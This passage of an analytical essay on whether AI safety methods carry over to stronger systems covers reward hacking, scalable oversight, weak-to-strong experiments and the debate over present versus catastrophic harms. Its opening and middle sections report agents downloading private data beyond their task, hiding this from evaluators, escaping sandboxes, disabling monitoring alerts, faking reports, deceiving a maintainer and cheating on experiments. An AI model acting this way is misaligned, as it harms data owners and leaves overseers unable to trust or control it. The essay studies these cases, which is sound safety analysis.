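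OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in mid-September, along with plans for a framework for such disclosures (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). It disclosed four others in October and classed two of them as critical (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one critical case, a model that was supposed to search for public information got into an organisation's internal system and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data. It kept its access even after its changes to the system had been undone, and did not tell its evaluators what it had done. In the other, a model got around a block on a government website to download 24 years of data on hospital beds.

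All four of the cases announced in October happened in June, before the new rules existed, so they don't show that the rules failed. OpenAI had discovered three of them only in August or September. Of the 19 incidents on its list by then, most dated from May or June. The announcements are therefore better evidence of how much the company had missed earlier than of what its agents were doing in October. They also suggest that OpenAI was now looking harder.

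Other companies also had accidents that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to break into a simulated network, and the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic told the model that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people, but found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack. The OpenAI agents had mostly tried to fool automated checks, and one had vetoed an email to a stranger because it would be social engineering. Mythos 5 deceived a person to complete its task, so the limited deception at Hugging Face is a poor guide to what other models will do.

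Nobody outside the companies could make them disclose most of these facts. Platformer pointed out that American law did not require OpenAI to publish so much detail about the intrusion. Alexander wondered whether the company had disclosed it only because law enforcement was already investigating, and how many similar cases had stayed secret. He described two proposals in Congress. One would require AI developers to publish safety cases, report critical incidents and accept audits, and the other would require them to be able to shut down their systems quickly. He thought it might be too soon to say that the intrusion had led to either proposal.

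OpenAI's new rules did not end the accidents. Whether they reduced the rate is not yet clear, because the company has not published how many agents ran before and after. On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened or turned off alerts from its internal monitoring during two coding tasks. The company had no satisfying explanation, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026). The most recent incident on OpenAI's October list dates from 6 October, well after the August changes. In that incident, a model assigned to check other models' work tried to upload fraudulent reports of the results.

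## Whether safety methods carry over from weaker to stronger systems

OpenAI wrote its new rules for the models it had in August 2026. They will reduce AGI risk only if they also work on much stronger models. The second part of the continuity claim is that such remedies do carry over. The remedies in the 2016 agenda offer a rough test of this, because over the past ten years the leading systems have gone from playing video games to writing software and doing research.

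### What became of the five problems

All five problems still occur, but the remedies have changed a great deal:

| Problem | Typical remedy in 2016 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Penalise changes to the environment | Developers mostly restrict what an agent can access |
| Reward hacking | Trip wires and rewards that are harder to fool | Still common; developers close loopholes and monitor models' reasoning |
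| Scalable oversight | Learn from a small amount of human feedback | Led to a standard way of training chatbots; a harder version is unsolved |
| Safe exploration | Practise where people can undo mistakes | Developers train and test agents in sandboxes |
| Distributional shift | Reweight the training data; detect unfamiliar inputs | Broader training data has helped; models may still behave differently in tests and in use |

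Penalties for side effects have carried over least. Researchers tested them mainly in small simulated worlds, where a program can list everything that might change. Nobody has such a list for a laptop full of files. A language model also needs no special penalty to learn that people value their photographs, because its training text includes so much about people. Yet that knowledge did not stop a coding agent from erasing a user's entire drive by mistake.

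Limiting the harm a system can do while it explores still works as a safety method, but it takes a new form. A sandbox limits the harm from a coding agent's mistakes, much as flying at a safe height does for a small drone. Unlike the drone, OpenAI's agents searched for a way out of their sandbox and found one, so the sandbox now also has to withstand the agent's attempts to escape.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows by comparing two definitions. In 2016 the problem was how to make good use of limited human oversight. For example, a cleaning robot's owner knows which concert tickets are rubbish but lacks the time to check each one. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, in which case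 even unlimited time would not be enough to check the work.

The same paper reports progress on the harder version in limited settings, but no documented case of a leading developer using these oversight methods in production. Developers have used control techniques more in practice. These techniques are meant to limit damage even if a model deliberately works against them, but nobody had yet fully shown that they make it safe to use a powerful model that may be misaligned.

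So the problems have lasted longer than the remedies, which supports the claim about causes more than the claim about remedies. But this is only weak evidence that the old remedies would fail on strong systems, because developers dropped some of them without trying them at scale.

### Learning from human preferences

The most successful remedy began as a way to save human effort. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* records a 2017 discussion with Kaufman in which Amodei said an intelligent system has to predict its environment, act on its predictions and pursue complex goals. He worried that researchers had mostly worked on the first two, and that if those got too far ahead, developers might reach AGI with little practice at specifying goals.

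That year Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for learning a goal from human choices. It works as follows:

1. An agent acts, and the software records short video clips of its behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A reward model learns to predict the person's choices.
4. The agent learns by reinforcement to raise the score that the reward model gives it. The person then judges some of its new clips, mainly those where the reward model is least certain.

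The reward model gives each clip a score *r*. The predicted chance that the person prefers clip A to clip B depends only on the difference between the scores:

*P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)*

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe in a formula, from about 900 human comparisons of video clips. Another simulated robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human judges approved, and the training formula does not distinguish between a clip that looks better and one that is better.

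OpenAI then applied the method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to a completely different kind of system, language models. In his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls that OpenAI first tried this in mid-2017, but the prototype was not promising enough to scale up. A larger team completed its first project with language models in 2019. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed that November.

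This is the best example of transfer in the field. A procedure first tested on simulated robots and video games also worked on models that write essays, with text in place of video clips. The weakness seen with the robot hand carried over too, since people who rate answers can reward a confident mistake that they don't notice. Raters also disagree, and a single reward model has to fit one score to all of them. Optimising strongly against that score leads to the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

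Learned rewards can also narrow a model's behaviour in strange ways. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment. The model settled on wedding parties as the most positive subject and described one whatever the prompt. A program scored the sentiment, so the story illustrates a weakness of learned rewards in general.

Christiano had not expected the simple method to be enough, because he thought that judging an action's consequences is hard and that a treacherous turn could do its damage before anyone corrected it. He wanted to get the method working so that people could build better versions, in which AI systems help the human judges.

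By 2026 he was much more worried. In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argued that present training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly. He described the available fixes as promising but partial. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he stressed that any such number is subjective.

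### Did the method speed up AI development?

A method that gets models to do what people want also makes them easier to sell. Some people concerned about AI risk therefore thought that work on RLHF had done more harm than good, and Christiano wrote his 2023 essay partly to answer them.

He argued that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and that training a model on good examples works nearly as well for products. He made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI, including his part in early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He also thought delay could backfire, because people would underestimate the models for longer and then improve them more abruptly when they realised their mistake.

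Oliver Habryka objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT's success had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that OpenAI already had a model trained on examples, and that the RLHF-trained successor was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use, could hold a conversation, and showed the public how good language models had already become.

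The two estimates partly measured different things, since Christiano's covered his own contribution and Habryka's covered a whole product. In the discussion under the essay, someone guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Habryka's $10 billion would then be 2% to 5% of that year's total, which is substantial but would not have decided whether powerful AI arrived. Neither man could measure what would have happened without RLHF.

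One contributor to the discussion found the most compelling argument against the work's impact to be that most follow-up methods had not worked very well on GPT-3. If a method needs a capable model to work at all, starting early on weak models helps less than Amodei hoped, and failure on a weak model is a poor reason to abandon the method.

### Reasons not to count on transfer

A safety method that stops working without anyone noticing can be worse than having none. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, warn that a technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could create a "false sense of security". A company with a good safety record on weak models might give strong ones more access than it otherwise would.

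They do not conclude that people should ignore present systems. They expect solutions to the safety problems of self-driving cars, for example, to help reduce the risk of extinction if those solutions generalise well, and they see research problems in working out which methods will generalise. They discuss the possible bad side effects of 29 research directions and stress that none is guaranteed to help. Their warning is therefore against assuming that safety methods will carry over, and it gives a strong reason to measure whether they do.

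Methods can also become obsolete when people stop building the kind of system they were made for. In the 1890s New York had more than 100,000 working horses, and their dung was a serious threat to public health. A city planner might reasonably have put money into better ways to remove it. Then cars replaced the horses. Collisions remained a danger, but knowing how to calm a runaway horse would not have led anyone to the airbag. Similarly, AGI might not be trained on a fixed body of data before release, or might not learn from rewards at all. Remedies that depend on either feature would be useless for a system without it.

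The last decade partly tests this argument. In 2016, safety researchers thought mainly about agents that learned a game or a simulated task from scratch, whereas the leading systems now learn from huge amounts of text first. RLHF carried over to these systems because it needs only two outputs and someone to compare them, but penalties that depend on a list of everything in the environment did not. So a method seems more likely to last if it assumes little about how the system works. But developers still use neural networks and reinforcement learning, so no safety method has yet had to carry over to a completely different kind of system.

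Christiano's *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022) makes an argument about public opinion, though people sometimes cite it as an argument that safety methods won't carry over to stronger systems. Several readers complained that the title was misleading. Christiano worried that companies would use alignment methods to make chatbots extremely inoffensive, and that annoyed users would turn against alignment as a whole. One commenter described a similar backlash after Stability AI removed sexual images from its image generator's training data, when some users responded by training their own models.

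Christiano said in the same essay that present systems are useful for testing alignment methods. He was particularly interested in training them to be honest, which he expected to become harder and more important once people can no longer check what models tell them. Stephen Casper, in a reply he called "not an objection", agreed about the backlash but rejected the idea that work on existential safety is separate from near-term work. Christiano largely agreed, but still wanted to be open about his own priority so that nobody would think making chatbots more polite reduces the risk of extinction.

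The deepest disagreement is with people who would not trust observed results even if they were good. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) attribute the extinction that MIRI expects partly to the field's limited understanding. On this view, good results from present models are little evidence about stronger systems, because researchers cannot explain why the methods work or when they will stop working.

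Someone can share much of that worry without thinking that present methods have failed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. He would find it a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus or those of a typical person, and would probably choose Claude.

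Christiano now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a theoretical backup in case present methods fail completely. Wanting a backup is a more modest reason for theoretical work than the demand for proof that Kaufman encountered in 2017. A backup is worth some effort even to someone who thinks present methods will probably carry over to stronger systems, because nobody knows how much warning there would be if they didn't.

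### Experts, novices and a model in between

Researchers can try to measure how well safety methods carry over to stronger systems before anyone builds AGI. One way is to test how well people can supervise a current model that knows more than they do. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's knowledge falls between that of two groups of people. For example, a model may know more medicine than members of the public but still make mistakes that doctors can recognise.

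The members of the public use an oversight method to try to get good medical advice from the model without help from the doctors, who then judge the result. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that researchers can measure the method by the gap between what the non-experts achieve and what experts would have achieved by supervising the model themselves. If a method closes the gap, people may be able to use it on a model that knows more than anyone.

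Bowman and colleagues ran an early version in 2022. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), people working with a model answered questions better than either did alone. Other researchers have found that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* applies the design to software. Its non-expert cannot fully specify a program or reliably check the finished code, so the researchers assess a list of what the program should do. The experiment is practical because this list is much easier to judge than the program, but a good list does not guarantee that the code follows it.

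Sandwiching works only where experts still know better than the model, because researchers can't otherwise check the result. It also provides little evidence about a model that is trying to mislead its supervisor, unless the researchers deliberately include one. Passing the test shows that a method helps novices with a model that experts could have corrected, which is a reasonable minimum requirement.

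### Weak models that teach strong ones

OpenAI's Collin Burns and colleagues replaced the people with a weaker model in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their procedure. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They trained a large model on those labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could have done. Then they calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

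*PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)*

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the large model could reach 80%. A student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A student that copies its teacher scores 0, and one that falls to 58% scores −0.1.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the subject. The teacher's labels show it which task to do, and it may not copy all of the mistakes in them. Burns and colleagues encouraged this by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. With that change, a GPT-2-level model could train GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. Results were much worse when the student learned to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the task RLHF depends on. There, ordinary training usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

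Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the strong student often did worse than its weak teachers when the data changed between training and use. They improved results by using several teachers and learning how much weight to give each. Their method gave more weight to the more accurate teachers and beat the alternatives by over 30% on unfamiliar data.

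The size of the gap between teacher and student also matters. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter student improved much more with a teacher of its own size than with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. That is discouraging if people will eventually have to teach a superintelligence. However, larger students also made better use of their teachers. The gain was larger when a 3-billion-parameter model taught a 7-billion one than when a 1.5-billion model taught a 3-billion one. Experiments on models this small cannot show which effect would be stronger in far more capable systems.

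*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is the most informative follow-up, and it tested transfer twice. Two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, using a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

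Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) next tested two of the resulting methods on other subjects. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made things worse on code. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

When Wen and colleagues applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The method corrects the teacher's labels by comparing them with the student's own leanings, and on Anthropic's data those leanings were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the leanings poorly, since they asked only for a forced choice between A and B, and they tried only one idea. Even so, this is a direct example of a safety method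 that looked nearly perfect on small models but brought no clear benefit on a large one.

The Claude agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct and had the student pick that, which made the teacher unnecessary. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read the result. If the researchers had not caught and disqualified these entries, they would have measured whether a trick transfers.

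More encouragingly, in August 2026 Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announced a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of faults such as deception. The best method against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and the trained model behaved better in long conversations with an automated auditor. This is relevant to Shah and colleagues' plan, which needs methods to hold only for the next several increases in scale. But a 4.5-fold increase is small compared with the gap between these models and the systems that worry MIRI.

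Both kinds of experiment leave out something important. Burns and colleagues pointed out that today's strong models were trained on plenty of human writing about the tasks in question, so a weak teacher only has to bring out what they already learned. That writing would not contain a superhuman model's best ideas. Such a model might also predict human errors very easily and learn to repeat them.

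### Safety scores that follow capability

Measurements of how well safety methods transfer are only as reliable as the benchmarks they use. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general ability. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score across many language models.

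Scores on many safety benchmarks rose closely with general capability, including scores on a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no safety work and still announce a safer product, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing". Some benchmarks did not show safety improving with capability. For instance, stronger models had more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon, so they were more dangerous on that measure.

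If the correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in scores between models. That leaves at most 19% for everything else, including safety methods. A higher score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that any particular method transferred. To test whether it did, researchers would have to compare two equally capable models, only one of which had received the method.

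The benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If models become more truthful simply because they have learned more facts, people still benefit, and researchers can work on other problems. But the faults that matter most for the continuity claim are those that greater capability does not fix. For example, a model that can produce the right answer but conceals it will not become more truthful by learning more facts.

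Benchmarks can also reward the wrong behaviour. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a user in crisis. Anthropic recommends that developers also count refusals of harmless requests and test long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

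### Models that are safe because they are limited

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report which concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but their confidence came mainly from the models' limited capabilities and less from safeguards and alignment training.

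They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company made no redactions, and its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion. A reviewer with more access might have found better or worse safeguards.

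This judgement is a problem for anyone who expects safety methods to carry over to stronger systems. If a model is safe because it cannot do much harm, its good record does not show that its more capable successors will be safe. As capability grows, that reason for confidence disappears, and safety would have to come from the methods. They may still work, but nobody has yet had to depend on them.

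Christiano had given a similar answer about a much weaker model, GPT-4, when a reader of his 2022 essay asked how he would judge whether it might kill everyone. His main point was that GPT-4 was not capable enough. For a model that might be, he would probably ask its developers to show what experiments made them confident and how well those experiments would detect the likely problems. Jurkovic and colleagues found that Anthropic could not yet give a satisfactory answer.

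There may not be much time left to find a safety method that carries over to stronger systems. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI will greatly accelerate AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, this time with much more access to private data. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

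## Whether present harms compete with catastrophic risk or lead to it

METR's reviewers were asking what damage Anthropic's models might do in future. Critics of the AI industry often reply that such questions draw attention away from the damage AI already does. The present harms they have in mind include discrimination, surveillance and lost work, whether or not anyone intended them. Software that rejects women's job applications may do so by accident, but a government that uses face recognition to track protesters does so deliberately, as does a company that replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot.

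Work on preventing extinction may take money and attention away from reducing present harms, a tradeoff that the continuity claim leaves out. But these harms might also make a catastrophe more likely. If so, reducing them would help prevent one, even though a biased hiring tool does not resemble an AI takeover.

### The distraction objection

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics responded within weeks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects several of their arguments. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru saw the warnings as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies, and questioned the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI to fearing it. Melanie Mitchell,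 of the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the destruction of humanity by AI was "very unlikely and speculative". She thought that focusing entirely on it took attention away from things that matter now.

In a June 2023 editorial, which Price (2024) quotes at length in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal *Nature* compared talk of AI doomsday to a magician's sleight of hand and called for "serious discussion about actual risks". Its editors thought the image of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

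AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates the social effects of automated decisions, makes a more developed version of this argument. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to how some people compare those risks with present ones. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a figure larger than any present harm. The 1% comes from expert opinion, because there is no data on how often AI ends civilisations. The method also assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh a violation of someone's rights, which many moral views reject.

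*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy groups in the global North for treating extinction as the most important risk while overlooking people who are already suffering elsewhere. It gives the example of misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which were doing damage before large language models existed. It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms poorly describes what people in the global South face.

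Swoboda and colleagues turn the popular form of the objection into an explicit argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, helps technology executives to dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, lets companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
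3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but so were tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

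This is persuasive about causes, but the objection doesn't need all four effects. Attention and money are limited, so a critic only has to show that concern about extinction takes some that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this may happen. For instance, developers worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased material from training data, which may do nothing about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claims of distraction are largely unsupported, based on evidence mostly from 2023 and 2024. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

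### Price's reply

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the *Nature* editorial broke a basic safety rule he calls "big bang, low bar". Under this rule, the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The evening before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in its booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management told investigators that it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights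 as a very crude upper limit on risk.

Someone who wants people to consider the risk of extinction therefore needs only to show that it is not negligible, while someone who wants to set it aside has to be extremely confident. Price doubts that *Nature* had the expertise to be that confident. He considers the objection that his rule would let anyone block anything by inventing a terrible enough disaster, and replies that it is reasonable to worry about this when probabilities are tiny, but that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. In one survey of machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

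The principle also addresses part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint, because it applies even without counting future generations. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths. The principle does not address the complaints about rights or the source of the probabilities, although on the second point Price notes that safety engineers often have to rely on expert judgement too.

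But the principle isn't enough to decide how to spend a budget. That depends on both the size of the risk and how much each project would reduce it. Someone can take extinction very seriously and still doubt that another research grant would make it less likely. The low bar also applies more widely than Price's examples suggest. Müller and Spielkamp describe a sequence in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity cannot deal with threats to its existence. If that is at all plausible, people must take it seriously too under Price's rule.

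### Attitudes, searches and grants

Researchers can test whether warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not tone.

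Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If warnings distract people, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms. The average changes in those ratings were:

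| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third and largest experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. The drop of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true change in that last case between −0.2 and +0.4, so any loss of concern was probably small. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

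*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that argues for the view in its title, notes that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results. Any bias she had was therefore probably not towards the result she found.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines, not the effect of reading such headlines for years. They also didn't test the newspaper editors, legislators and foundation directors whom critics accuse of being distracted. The main ratings involved no trade-off, so participants could rate every danger ten out of ten, whereas a regulator has to divide a limited staff among them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the paper's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not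 automatically come at the expense of present ones.

Evidence about institutions is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on a 2023 review of laws, online searches and grants, which found little sign of distraction. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Searches for people and organisations that work on AI ethics mostly held steady or rose after the risk of extinction became a news story. In the review's statistical model of the search data, more interest in existential risk went with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased software. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model left out many other things that could affect searches, so it adds little evidence.

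The evidence from grants is similar. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the warnings about extinction had become prominent. This rules out a sudden collapse in the group's funding, but nobody knows how much it would have received without the warnings. The clearest sign of competition was the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

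### Media, money and people

"Distraction" can refer to competition for several resources. *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (Krakovna, 2018) considers three of them and finds real competition only for media attention. Krakovna thought coverage of superintelligence was so alarmist that she would have been happy for journalists to drop the subject and write about present systems. She argued that donors to long-term research, such as the Open Philanthropy Project and Elon Musk, would not have funded anything else, and compared the two budgets to separate, growing pies. She also thought the long-term field was too small to draw many researchers away from other work, and that it attracted people with different motives.

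Given Hoes and Gilardi's results, her judgement about media attention looks too gloomy, at least about readers' concern. But she may have been right about what journalists should cover. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the story. Concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. A campaigner whose only aim is to prevent extinction may therefore do better by talking about jobs than about extinction.

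Her argument about money is weaker now, because it depended on donors who would pay for nothing else, and governments now fund this research too. Müller and Spielkamp cite the UK's Alignment Project, which is supported by several governments as well as companies and philanthropists. A government could have spent the same money on enforcing discrimination law, so the two can compete for funding, but this doesn't show that any government cut one to pay for the other.

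The argument about people has weakened in a similar way. Someone who cares mainly about social justice will probably still choose to study biased algorithms. But many safety researchers now work for large companies, which can move them between problems, as OpenAI did when it shifted staff to security and alignment after the Hugging Face intrusion. So Krakovna's conclusion may still be true, but two of her reasons for it were based on a much smaller field with more specialised donors.

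### Harms that help to cause a catastrophe

If present harms contribute to catastrophes, work on those harms may be part of the work on catastrophic risk rather than competing with it. This would be a second kind of continuity. Unlike in the kind Amodei had in mind, the present harm would be one of the causes of the catastrophe, so the two need not look alike. Redwood Research, for example, worries that misbehaving agents could leave a foothold for a more dangerous system. That example involves accidents, but discrimination and surveillance might contribute too.

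Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, take the idea of a risk factor from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, without being a catastrophe itself. War between great powers is the usual example. They suggest several ways in which existing AI could have this effect:

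- Rivalry over AI between states could raise the risk of nuclear war. It could also lead developers to neglect safety precautions, and so increase the risk from AGI itself.
- Social media feeds that select for anger and attention could spread false beliefs and make people trust governments less. During a worse pandemic than COVID-19, fewer people might then accept vaccines or quarantine.
- Cheap surveillance could help a repressive government to stay in power indefinitely. If such a regime spread across the world and became permanent, Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

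Even a small risk factor can matter. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic is 2%, and misinformation raises that chance by a tenth, to 2.2%. That adds as much risk as a new danger with a 1 in 500 chance of causing such a catastrophe. These figures are invented, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give none of their own. They also leave out most of AI's benefits. Since AI may help people design vaccines as well as viruses, their work cannot show whether it makes pandemics more dangerous overall.

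*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes harms that also combine with one another. The usual picture of existential risk is "decisive", meaning that one sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or permanently cripples civilisation. Kasirzadeh proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

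She illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. Convincing fakes have made it almost impossible to establish facts in public. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and AI helps small laboratories to make deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has become normal in democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could probably manage any one of these problems, but together they make each other worse, much as minor faults combined at Three Mile Island. For example, a country that cannot agree on facts will find it harder to respond to an attack on its power supply.

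The scenario is a thought experiment and doesn't show how close any real society is to such a threshold. Repeated shocks can also make a society stronger. A country that has lived through several large cyberattacks may have better backups than one that has had none. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but her assumption that the overall trend is towards fragility needs evidence.

If she is right, the remedies will often have nothing to do with training AI systems. Privacy law, unemployment insurance and secure power grids would all reduce the risk of catastrophe, while a better reward function might not. This kind of continuity is therefore a reason to start with present problems, but it doesn't show that the same technical methods will work on AGI.

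### From lost jobs to lost control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed route from a present harm to a catastrophe. David Krueger, who objected to the word "accident", is a co-author. In their account, people could lose control of their future even if no AI system deceives anyone or seizes power, and each does what its owner wants.

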